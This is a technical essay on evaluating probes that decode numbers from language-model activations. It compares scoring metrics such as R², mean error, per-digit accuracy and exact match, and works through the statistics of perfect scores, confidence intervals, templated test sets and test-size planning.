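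### Holding out a country or a century

Gurnee and Tegmark had used splits by country the year before, for a different reason. They ran place names through Llama 2 models and trained ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. The probes did well on a random split, but the models might only represent which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could then learn the coordinates of each country's centre from the training labels and predict them for every place in that country, even if the model didn't represent where the countries are. The same concern applies to ten separate directions for the ten digits.

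A random split leaves places from nearly every country in the training set, so it can't show how well a probe works on a country absent from training. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out one whole country at a time. They did the same with American states and New York City boroughs and, for probes that predict dates, with centuries, decades and years.

They measured the proximity error. For a given place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Zero is best, and random predictions give 0.5. The table shows the average proximity errors for the largest model, Llama 2 70B. The ordinary split is their default, in which every block has examples in both the training and test sets.

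| Names | Block held out | Ordinary split | Block held out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for a held-out country is more than twice as large as before, but still much lower than random guessing would give. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the held-out countries tended to be in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right place. They took this as weak evidence that the models represent location and that the probes memorise how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They also noted that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same result.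 For example, if a model represented continents as well as countries, a probe could place a held-out country on the right continent.

The probe generalized much better on dates, where holding out a century raised the error by only 0.004. This is an easier test than predicting dates outside the training range, because most centuries have training examples on both sides and a linear probe can interpolate between them.

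Another test left whole types of entity out of the training data. For songs, films and books, this raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271, so the probe's ability to predict dates carried over only partly from one type of work to another. For historical figures, the error stayed at 0.149.

Results were worst for New York, where the error with a borough held out was 0.433, close to random. Garg later found a possible explanation for the better results on the ordinary split by predicting the coordinates from the spelling of the names alone. For New York, spelling reached an R² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that a predictor explains) of 0.33 and the Llama 2 70B probe reached 0.36, a difference within the margin of error. For places in the world, spelling reached 0.61 and the probe 0.91, so the activations clearly added information beyond spelling there.

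Gurnee and Tegmark's ordinary split already kept New York locations in the same complex on the same side, along with works by the same creator. For songs, films and books, predictions from spelling alone reached an R² of only 0.16. Garg notes that this may be because cues learned from one creator's titles didn't help with another's. In New York, borough names and some numbers recur across complexes, so grouping by complex does not remove these cues. The digit experiment also has a recurring cue, because held-out and training numbers with the same units digit end in the same Mistral token.

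## Average error and exact match for numbers with several digits

How a researcher scores a probe's predictions on held-out numbers depends on the question. The average error is used to check whether the activations hold a number's approximate size. The count of correct digits, or of correct whole numbers, is used to check whether they hold its digits. These scores can rank the same two probes in opposite orders.

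### Six ways to score a prediction

Let yᵢ be the true value of example i, ŷᵢ the predicted value, ȳ the average of the true values, and n the number of examples.

- Mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|
- Mean squared error on a log scale = (1/n) Σ (log₂ ŷᵢ − log₂ yᵢ)². The unit on this scale is the bit, and an error of one bit means that the prediction is off by a factor of 2.
- R² = 1 − Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)². A perfect probe gets 1, a probe that always predicts the average gets 0, and anything worse than that gets a negative score. For a probe that predicts logarithms, the same formula applies to the logarithms.
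- Accuracy within 1% = the share of examples with |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| < 0.01 yᵢ
- Per-digit accuracy, aⱼ = the share of examples on which the digit in place j is right
- Exact match = the share of examples on which every digit is right

Many papers also report the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the predictions and the true values are to lying on a straight line. A high correlation is easier to achieve than a high R², since a probe that always predicts half the true value has a perfect correlation.

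Counting correct digits is simple for Levy and Geva, because each of their probes reads the digit in a fixed place. When the output is text of any length, its digits must first be lined up with those of the true value. *Number Cookbook* (2024), which introduces a test of how well language models handle numbers, lines up the whole-number parts from the right and the decimal parts from the left. It counts missing digits as wrong and scores the difference in length separately. For a true value of 31415.92653582 and an answer of 425.925535321, 8 of the 13 digits match and the lengths of the two parts differ by 3 in total. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports both of these scores and exact match, which it also breaks down by the length of the numbers.

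*Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) uses a score based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. If the correct answer is 833, an answer of 83 has an edit distance of only 1 because it is missing one digit, but it is off by 750, and only one digit matches when the two numbers are aligned from the right.

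### Where the scores disagree

| True value | Prediction | Error | Within 1%? | Wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 833 | 834 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 833 | 633 | 200 | No | 1 |
| 399 | 400 | 1 | Yes | 3 |

Unlike the count of wrong digits, the average error depends on which place a wrong digit is in. Two different digits picked at random are about 3.67 apart on average. A hundreds probe that gives a random wrong digit 2% of the time therefore adds 0.02 × 3.67 × 100, or about 7.3, to the mean absolute error, while a units probe with the same error rate adds about 0.07.

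An average also leaves open how many predictions were wrong. A mean absolute error of 0.5 over 200 numbers can come from one error of 100, which is an exact match of 99.5%, or from a hundred errors of 1, which is an exact match of 50%. If the predictions are whole numbers, the mean squared error on the ordinary scale narrows this down:

(mean absolute error)² / (mean squared error) ≤ share of wrong numbers ≤ mean absolute error

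The upper limit holds because every wrong whole number is off by at least 1. The lower limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A single error of 100 gives a mean squared error of 50, so the lower limit is 0.25/50, or 0.5%, which is exactly the share of wrong numbers. A hundred errors of 1 give a mean squared error of 0.5, and both limits are then 50%. R² does little to distinguish the two cases. With true values spread evenly from 1 to 2,000, it is 0.99985 in the first and 0.9999985 in the second.

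Two hypothetical probes for the numbers from 0 to 999 show the disagreement more clearly. The size probe predicts the whole number with normally distributed error (standard deviation 3), then rounds. The digit probe reads the three digits separately and gets each one wrong 2% of the time, at random.

| Score | Size probe | Digit probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13% | 94% |
| Hundreds digit right | 98% | 98% |
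| Tens digit right | 76% | 98% |
| Units digit right | 13% | 98% |
| Mean absolute error | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| R² | 0.9999 | 0.96 |

The digit probe is far better by exact match and far worse by average error, and both rankings are valid. Reporting both scores gives the reader a clue about the kind of mistakes the probe makes, which a single score can't do. Llama's own arithmetic mistakes resemble the digit probe's, since most of its wrong answers are off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

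### From per-digit accuracy to exact match

Some studies report only how often each digit was right. Suppose that four probes each read one digit of 200 numbers with 98% accuracy, so that each makes 4 mistakes. If the mistakes all fall on different numbers, 16 numbers are wrong and exact match is 92%. If all four probes fail on the same 4 numbers, exact match is 98%. If the mistakes are independent, the accuracies multiply and exact match is about 92.2% (0.98⁴).

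The same reasoning works for any number of digits:

1 − Σ (1 − aⱼ) ≤ exact match ≤ the smallest aⱼ

When all the accuracies are high, their product is close to the lower limit, because rare, independent mistakes seldom fall on the same number. But mistakes can easily be dependent. For the size probe above, the product of the three accuracies is about 10%, but the exact match is 13%, almost at the upper limit. The probe gets the units digit right only when its estimate is very close, and then the other two digits are nearly always right too.

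Sun and colleagues report six accuracies that can serve as a real example. They trained small neural networks on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B to read the digits of the two numbers in a sum. The 240 sums and the error counts below are calculated from their percentages and the size of their held-out set.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Exact match if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
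| First number | 95.0% (12 errors) | 88.3% (28 errors) | 95.0% (12 errors) | 79.7% | 78.3% to 88.3% |
| Second number | 98.3% (4 errors) | 99.6% (1 error) | 100% (0 errors) | 97.9% | 97.9% to 98.3% |

For the first number, the exact-match accuracies consistent with the per-digit accuracies span ten percentage points. For the second number, the range is so narrow that it hardly matters whether the mistakes in different digits are independent.

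Base 2 needs eleven digits, which lowers its exact match, 0.28 at Mistral's best layer. By the same calculation, if all eleven probes were equally accurate and their mistakes independent, each would be right about 89% of the time, because 0.89¹¹ is about 0.28. Four digits at 89% would give an exact match of about 63%, so per-digit accuracy would have been a fairer way to compare base 2 with base 10.

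### High correlation with few accurate predictions

Levy and Geva contrast their probes with the linear probes of Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), who scored theirs by average error in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. Zhu, Dai and Sui wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits, with both numbers in a question the same length. They used 80% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 10% (900 questions) for testing.

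The researchers ran the questions through Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and fitted a ridge probe at every layer. Because the numbers ranged from 10 to almost 10 billion, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of the value. For each of the two numbers in a question, the researchers used the activation at its last digit, and for the model's own answer, they used the activation at the last token of the input.

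Correlation and R² were high at every layer. But fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true value at every layer of all three models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the values of numbers linearly, but that a linear probe cannot reconstruct them precisely.

The two results are compatible because R² compares the errors with the spread of the true values, and here the spread was enormous. Suppose the logarithms were spread evenly from log₂ 10, about 3.3, to log₂ 10¹⁰, about 33.2. Their standard deviation would be the range divided by √12, or about 8.6 bits. An R² of 0.999 leaves one thousandth of the variance, so the errors have a standard deviation of

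8.6 × √0.001 ≈ 0.27 bits

which is a factor of about 1.2. A prediction is within 1% only if it is off by less than about 0.014 bits. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 4% of predictions are that close. For half of them to be within 1%, R² would have to be about 0.999994.

A probe could get a high R² from the length of the numbers alone. Suppose a probe can only count digits, so it gives the same prediction for every four-digit number. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.85 bits and its R² is still 0.99, but only about 1% of its predictions are within 1% of the true value. Zhu and colleagues saw something like this in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, where numbers of the same length formed horizontal lines in a plot of predictions against true values. By layer 10 the predictions were very close to the true values, and by layer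 30 they had become noisy again.

They also ran a control for the length of the numbers. For each question, they generated a random number of the same length as the two in the question and trained probes to predict it from the same activations. A probe that had picked up only the length would do as well on the random number as on the real ones. The probes had a clearly lower mean squared error on the real ones, so they had picked up more than the length.

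Another experiment used eight-digit numbers and probed at each digit for the value of the digits so far, such as 123 at the 3 of 12345678. The share of predictions within 1% fell significantly as the number got longer, while correlation, R² and mean squared error stayed about the same. Mean squared error depends mostly on the worst predictions, so it can stay about the same even when fewer predictions are within 1%.

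Accuracy within 1% gets easier to satisfy as numbers grow. A prediction within 1% of 45 always rounds to 45, but a prediction for 5 billion can be off by almost 50 million and still count.

The choice of score matters just as much when researchers edit activations. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations in the direction their probe associated with larger answers, and counted any increase in the model's answer as a success. The success rate reached 73%. When Levy and Geva adapted the method to aim for a specific number, in a different model and on a different task, it succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

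Another result from Zhu and colleagues fits the idea that the model calculates with separate digits better than the idea that it calculates with whole values. For the question 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the 7 with the one from the same position in a question with 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9. A probe can read the value so far, 567, at that position, but the model did not calculate as if 567 had become 999.

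### Was the representation imprecise, or the probe?

Zhu and colleagues considered two explanations for the imprecision. The models might encode numbers non-linearly, or they might not store them precisely. Small neural networks with 256 hidden units did no better than the linear probes, which seems to be evidence against a non-linear encoding.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, attribute the errors to the probe. They measured exact match on the embeddings of the tokens 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They compared a linear probe and a probe for the logarithm, whose outputs they rounded to the nearest whole number, with a sinusoidal probe. The sinusoidal probe gives each of the thousand numbers a score built from waves of different lengths and picks the highest-scoring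 number.

Each number has only one vector in a given model, so the probe was not trained on any of the held-out numbers. With 20-fold cross-validation, the sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect on most of the models and almost always beat the other probes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose vectors do not show the wave pattern clearly. The sinusoidal probe scored zero when the researchers shuffled the vectors or replaced them with random ones.

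This is good evidence that a low exact match can come from a badly chosen probe, at least for single tokens up to 999. It doesn't show that the same models represent ten-digit numbers precisely at a single token. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) later reported exact match above 90% in most cases for held-out numbers in ordinary text, but these numbers also went up to 999.

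Exact match also makes it easy to list the failures. Kadlčík and colleagues report that the sinusoidal probe for Llama 3 1B misread four tokens in a thousand (0, 4, 977 and 999), for an accuracy of 99.6%. All four are near the ends of the range, which an average would not have shown.

### Two regression studies from 2026

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, gave the model sequences of 29 numbers between 0 and 999 and asked for the next one. The series of steps between numbers repeated, though no number did. In one sequence, 409 followed 417, a step of −8. When the series of steps repeated, the number after 450 had to be 442.

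Over 10,000 sequences, the model's mean absolute error was 4.27 and its R² was 0.9958. The study presents the R² as a sign of strong pattern recognition, but repeating the last number in the sequence would do about as well. The repeating steps were whole numbers from −9 to 9, excluding 0. If they were equally common, this strategy would have a mean absolute error of 5. If the numbers were also spread evenly from 0 to 999, its R² would be 0.9996, higher than the model's.

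That does not mean the model was repeating the last number. On the same assumption about the spread, an R² of 0.9958 implies a mean squared error of about 350, and by the earlier inequality, at least 5% of the answers were wrong. The model could have been exactly right on up to 95% of the sequences and badly wrong on the rest, or slightly wrong on most of them. Measuring exact match would have distinguished these cases. The researchers ran their later experiments on sequences where the model's error was zero, so it was exactly right on at least some.

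They also trained linear probes by ordinary least squares on 4,500 examples and tested them on 500. One set read the step that the model needed to copy, at the token where that step first occurred. Another read the last number in the sequence, at that number's token. For the step, R² rose above 0.8 after layer 7 and stayed fairly stable through the first 16 layers. For the last number, the error grew and R² fell after layer 8.

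An R² of 0.8 leaves a typical error of about 2.5 for steps between −9 and 9, so only about one prediction in six would round to the right step. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 999, the same R² would leave a typical error of about 129.

As a control, the researchers swapped the positions, and tried to read the step at the last number's token and the last number at the step's token. (A caption describes the controls as shuffled labels instead.) For the steps, the control R² was negative, which is less dramatic than it sounds. With n training examples and d weights, and activations that behave like random Gaussian vectors, the expected squared error of least squares on new examples is

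σ² (1 + d / (n − d − 1))

where σ² is the variance that no linear probe could predict. For n = 4,500 and d = 4,096, this is about 11σ². A probe with nothing to read would therefore have an R² of about −10, whereas one that always guessed the average would get 0. The formula also suggests that the real probes understate what is there. An R² of 0.8 under these conditions would be compatible with about 0.98 for a linear probe with unlimited training data.

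Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, used ridge probes on the logarithm, as Zhu and colleagues had done. They tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also tested numbers from scientific papers. Besides R², they give a median relative error, defined as

2^m − 1

where m is the median distance between the predicted and the true logarithm.

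For Mistral 7B, the best layer had an R² above 0.998 on the artificial pairs, with a median relative error of 2.3%. If the errors followed a bell curve, an R² of 0.998 would correspond to a median error of about 17%. So either R² was well above 0.998, or a minority of bad predictions accounted for most of the squared error. On the scientific papers, R² was only 0.51, but the median error was 19%. On the data of Zhu and colleagues, the imaginary probe that could only count digits would have an R² of 0.99, much better than the probe for scientific papers, but a median error of 58%, which is much worse.

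Even a median error of 2.3% depended on the notation. A probe trained on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. Yuchi and colleagues write that the accurate probes had overfitted to very specific prompts.

They also used the predicted values to decide which number in a pair was larger. Across the models, this worked less well when the two numbers were within a factor of 2 of each other, and no better than guessing when they were within about 15%. A separate probe, trained directly to classify which number was larger, was right more than 95% of the time in the higher layers. Like the sinusoidal probe, it recovered information from the activations that a regression on the value did not.

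### What a perfect score leaves out

If a probe gets every digit right on a test set, its mean absolute error is 0 and its R² is 1, so these measures add no information. But scores that are perfect only after rounding don't show that every digit is right. For numbers spread evenly up to 2,000, an R² of 0.995 rounds up to 1.00, yet the typical error is about 41. Similarly, a probe can have 100% of its predictions within 1% of the true value and still read 1,472 as 1,486. Perfect accuracy on the digit in one place also doesn't show that the probe gets the other digits right.

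Exact match of 100% has a different gap, because rounding discards the distance between the probe's raw output and the nearest wrong answer. For a circular probe in base 10, we can define the margin of a digit as

margin = 18° − |angle − target angle|

The margin for a digit is positive when the probe gets the digit right and negative when it gets it wrong. If the probe outputs a number that is rounded to the nearest digit, the margin is 0.5 minus the distance between the output before rounding and the true digit. If the probe scores every candidate digit, the margin is the true digit's score minus the highest score among the other digits.

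In the invented reading of 1,472 from earlier, the margins were 11.1° for the thousands digit, 13.4° for the hundreds, 14.0° for the tens and 3.3° for the units. The margin for the whole number is the smallest of these, 3.3°. Under exact match, this reading gets the same score as one in which every angle is right to within a degree.

A difference in average error matters when conditions change. Suppose the angles from one set of probes scatter around their targets with a standard deviation of 3°, and the angles from a second set with a standard deviation of 5°, independently for each digit. On 200 four-digit numbers, the first set is practically certain to get a perfect score, and the second has a 78% chance of one. If a change such as placing the numbers in sentences doubles the scatter, exact match falls to about 99% for the first set and about 74% for the second.

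The margins are worth reporting along with a perfect score. For 200 four-digit numbers there are 800 margins, and the smallest one, together with the value that 95% of them exceed, would show how close the probes came to a mistake. Levy and Geva report accuracies but not angles, so we can't tell how close the probes came on Mistral, where the score was perfect.

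## What n correct answers out of n establish

Levy and Geva's probes for Mistral read all 200 test numbers correctly. From this count we can calculate how low the probes' true accuracy could plausibly be. The calculation assumes that the 200 numbers are independent random draws from the population the claim is about, and that the researchers fixed the probes before seeing the answers. Levy and Geva did not quite meet the second assumption, because they picked the layer by its score.

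### The lower bound and the rule of three

Let p be the probes' true accuracy, the share of all numbers in the population that they would read correctly. The probes read one randomly chosen number correctly with probability p, and they read n independently chosen numbers all correctly with probability pⁿ.

If p were 96%, the score of Llama's best layer, 200 right answers in a row would happen about three times in 10,000. At 99% it would happen 13% of the time, and at 99.9%, 82% of the time. A perfect score on 200 numbers is therefore strong evidence against 96% but weak evidence against 99%.

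The lower bound is the accuracy at which a perfect score has a probability of exactly 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 200, the bound is 98.5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is about e^(−3/n), which for large n is close to 1 − 3/n. This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, is easy to calculate in one's head.

| Correct answers, with no errors | Lower bound | 1 − 3/n |
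|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1% | 85.0% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The 95% describes the method. If the true accuracy is below 98.5%, a perfect score on 200 numbers occurs less than 5% of the time, so someone who always concludes from a perfect score that the accuracy is at least 98.5% will be wrong less than 5% of the time in such cases. This does not mean that the accuracy has a 95% probability of being above 98.5%, because that claim requires a prior. The 5% is a convention, and using 1% instead lowers the bound for 200 numbers to 97.7%.

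A single mistake would have lowered the bound by less than one percentage point. With 199 right out of 200, the bound is the accuracy at which the chance of at most one error is 5%, which is 97.65%.

### Error bars with no width

The error bar that most people learn first uses the standard error,

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed accuracy. The 95% interval is p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If every answer is right, then p̂ = 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, 3 right answers out of 3 would prove that the probe never fails. With one to three errors in 200 the formula has a different problem, because the upper end of the interval goes past 100%.

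The bootstrap estimates a score's uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the observed results and measuring how much the score varies. It doesn't work for a perfect score, because samples drawn from 200 right answers contain only right answers, so the score never varies.

The standard-error formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this approximation works for small tests of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They ran this whole procedure, which produces 80,000 tests, five times. For each test they computed intervals by several methods, then counted how often each method's intervals contained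 the true accuracy.

At 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the standard error contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap also did badly. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both came close to 95% at every size. The Wilson interval is an older formula that uses the standard error at the hypothesised accuracy instead of the observed one.

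The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over accuracies from 0% to 100%, most of which are far from either end. Coverage is much worse near 100%. A probe with a true accuracy of 99.5% gets a perfect score on 200 numbers 37% of the time, and each time the interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy, so the interval's actual coverage is about 63%.

| Method (two-sided, 95%) | 20 right out of 20 | 200 right out of 200 |
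|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 98.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 98.2% to 99.99% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval is the two-sided version of the lower bound derived above. It allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so after a perfect score its lower end is 0.025^(1/n), a little below the one-sided bound. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, so its actual coverage is usually higher. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice and recommend the other two intervals. As the table shows, the choice hardly matters after a perfect score.

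The Bayesian version starts from a prior, a distribution of beliefs about p before the test. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n right answers out of n, the probability that the true accuracy is below x is

x^(n+1)

so there is a 95% probability that it is above 0.05^(1/(n+1)). This is the earlier bound with one extra right answer, and for 200 numbers it is again 98.5%. The table uses the middle 95% of the distribution, as the code published with the study does, which has the odd effect that the interval leaves out 100%, the score that was actually observed.

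The Bayesian version also gives probabilities for future tests. With a uniform prior and 200 correct answers out of 200, the next answer has a 201/202 chance of being correct, or 99.5%. The chance that a second set of 200 would also be perfect is 201/401, or just over 50%.

These figures depend on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, also a common choice, puts more weight than the uniform prior on accuracies near 0% and 100%, which raises the one-sided bound from 98.5% to about 99.0%. Neither prior gives any weight to an accuracy of exactly 100%, so no number of correct answers can show that the accuracy is 100%. The simulations also favour the uniform prior somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard error.

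### Parts of the test set

A perfect score gives a much weaker lower bound on accuracy for a subset of the numbers than for the whole range. Each hundreds digit occurs in 200 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000, so a random test set of 200 contains about 20 of each. If the probes read all 20 numbers with a 7 in the hundreds place correctly, the lower bound on their accuracy for such numbers is 86%.

| Part of the range | Expected in a test of 200 | Lower bound if all are right |
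|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 200 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 100 | 97.0% |
| 7 in the hundreds place | 20 | 86% |
| 10 to 99 | 9 | 72% |
| 4 in the hundreds place and 7 in the tens place | 2 | 22% |
| 1 to 9 | about 1 | 5% |

The last row is generous, because a random split leaves all nine one-digit numbers out of the test set about 39% of the time. The probes could then fail on all nine and still get a perfect score.

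Computing separate bounds for many parts of a test usually calls for a correction, because each added bound makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. A perfect score is an exception, because if the true accuracy on any one of the ten hundreds digits were below 86%, the whole test would have had less than a 5% chance of coming out perfect. All ten bounds therefore hold at once without a correction. They also constrain each other, because if the probes were only 86% accurate on 7s, a perfect score would have about a 5% chance even with no errors on the other nine digits, and any errors there would lower it further.

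### When examples share a template

Raising p to the power n is only valid if one right answer doesn't make the next one more likely. Suppose a researcher writes 20 sentence templates and makes ten prompts from each by changing a number, for 200 prompts in total. If the wording alone decides whether the probe works, the ten prompts from a template are either all right or all wrong. The researcher then has only 20 independent results, and the lower bound is 86.1%.

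Survey statisticians describe the cases in between with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of examples in each group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results within a group are. It is 0 if the group makes no difference and 1 if it decides everything. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate lower bound |
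|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 86.1% |

The first and last rows are exact, but the others are rough because the chance of a perfect score depends on more than ρ. For example, if each template has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution as in Bowyer and colleagues' model for grouped questions, then ρ = 0.5 gives a bound of about 95%, not 92%.

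Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ for tests of language models, including GSM-Symbolic, which fills each of its templates for grade-school maths problems in many ways. On the pilot data, ρ was 0.74 for a small model trained for mathematics, so a second problem from the same template added little information. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

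The results for coding tasks were very different. For SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories, the typical ρ between tasks from the same repository was under 0.04. These scores come from language models answering questions, not from probes, and are well below 100%. But they show that knowing the examples come in groups is not enough to estimate ρ.

The intraclass correlation cannot be estimated from a perfect score, because it compares the variation between groups with the total variation, and both are zero when every answer is right. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction for grouped data, are also zero, because they are calculated using deviations from the average. Resampling whole templates gives 100% every time.

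Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, from 10 questions in 2 groups up to 300 questions in 60 groups. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every size. When the data contain no errors, though, even this method's estimate of ρ depends mostly on the prior.

Qiu avoids this problem by estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot study or the results of earlier systems on the same test. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage back to 93–98% on the maths problems that came from few templates. For a probe with a perfect score, a researcher could estimate ρ from the errors of a weaker probe, such as one from an earlier layer. That estimate would be rough, since Qiu warns that ρ is specific to a particular pairing of model and test. Without any such data, the cautious choice is to count templates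 instead of prompts.

Levy and Geva presented each number once and on its own, so they had no templates to worry about. Their numbers do form groups in another sense. If the hundreds probe confused 7 with 8, it might misread most of the 7s in the test set, and those errors would be anything but independent. This does less damage to the bound than the templates do, because there are only ten hundreds digits and a random 200 numbers will almost certainly include them all. In Qiu's formula for the variance of a score, the part that comes from differences between groups has the factor

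1 − t/T

where t is the number of groups in the test and T is the number that exist. With ten digits out of ten, the factor is zero. With 20 templates out of all the sentences that someone might write, it is practically one. On the two tests above, predictions of how much the score would vary were off by 13–35% when they left out such corrections.

### Planning the size of a test

Turning the lower bound around gives the number of examples a perfect score must have to support a given accuracy:

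n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

If a probe makes no errors, it takes 59 test examples to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 95%, 299 to show at least 99%, and 2,995 to show at least 99.9%. Allowing one error raises the number needed for 99% from 299 to 473.

A good probe can easily fail a test that requires 299 correct answers out of 299 to establish 99% accuracy. If its true accuracy is 99.5%, it passes only 22% of the time. To have about a three in four chance of passing, it needs a true accuracy of 99.9%. As a rule of thumb, the true error rate should be about a tenth of the rate the test is meant to rule out.

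In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that commonly used probing datasets had anywhere from a few hundred to more than 100,000 examples, and knew of no quantitative method for choosing the size. They proposed one for comparisons, such as whether a probe does better on one model's activations than on another's. The researcher measures the difference between the two scores in a small pilot study. A formula from learning theory then gives the number of training examples at which each probe's accuracy should be within half that difference of the best it could achieve.

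To check the recommendations, they estimated the statistical power of the comparison, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and aimed for at least 0.8. For telling past from present tense, 1,024 test examples were too few to show that BERT, a language model from 2018, gave better activations than GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. The power was sufficient with 4,096 test examples and 16,384 training examples.

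Depending on the size of the pilot study, the formula gave a requirement of between 158,315 and 4.6 million training examples for this comparison, roughly 10 to 280 times as many as turned out to be enough. The study also miscounts the possible probes used in the formula. Each of the D + 1 weights can take 2³² values, so there are (2³²)^(D+1) possible probes, but the study uses 2³² × (D + 1). For activations with 4,096 entries and 65,536 training examples, the study's count guarantees an accuracy within 0.039 of the best possible. The correct count raises that margin to about 1.7, which guarantees nothing because an accuracy can't be off by more than 1. The power estimates don't depend on the formula, so this error doesn't affect them.

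A lower bound on a probe's accuracy from held-out examples does not depend on how many weights the probe has, because the held-out answers were not used to fit them. The bound for 200 correct answers out of 200 is the same for a probe with 10 weights as for one with 8,192.

The range can also be too small to supply the test set. Supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy takes 2,995 held-out numbers, but the range from 1 to 2,000 contains only 2,000.

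### When no untested numbers are left

Levy and Geva's training and validation sets together contain every number in the range up to 2,000, so the 98.5% bound can't apply to the fitted probes' accuracy on further numbers in that range.

It can refer to what would happen with another random split, where new probes would be fitted to a different 1,800 numbers. Suppose that some numbers are hard, meaning that the probes misread them whenever they are left out of training, and that the rest are easy. A perfect score then means that all the hard numbers happened to be in the training set. If there are h hard numbers, the chance of this is roughly 0.9 to the power h. An exact calculation, which accounts for drawing without replacement, gives 5.1% for 28 hard numbers and 4.6% for 29. At the 5% level, the perfect score is therefore compatible with up to 28 hard numbers, or 1.4% of the range. The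 average accuracy over many splits would then be at least 98.6%, slightly better than the usual bound because the range is finite.

The claim that another split would also give a perfect score has much weaker support. The experiment tested only one split, and for one success in one trial the formula gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/1), or 5%, on the chance of a perfect score. That chance would be about 5% if there were 28 hard numbers. Fitting ten probes by cross-validation, with each number held out once, would show directly how many numbers are hard.

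The interval doesn't apply to larger numbers or to numbers in sentences, because the test could not have included either. A bound for numbers in sentences requires a sample of sentences, which again raises the problem of shared templates.

### Four wrong numbers in a thousand

Kadlčík and colleagues tested a whole range of numbers, from 0 to 999, with probes that decode numbers from the embeddings of single tokens. Each number had only one vector, so any number they held out was a class absent from the probe's training data.

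Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by giving every number a code. The code for 472 is a list of the heights of many waves of different lengths at the point 472, and it can be computed whether or not 472 was in the training set. The probe has two learned tables of weights. One reduces the embedding to 100 values, and the other turns each number's code into 100 values. The score for a number is the product of the two lists, multiplied entry by entry and added up:

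score = (W_out s) · (W_in x)

where x is the embedding and s is the code. During training the probe only has to tell the training numbers apart, but in the test it must choose among all thousand. Levy and Geva's probe for base 2000 also read the whole number at once and failed almost completely, but it had only one wave, with all 2,000 numbers crowded onto a single circle.

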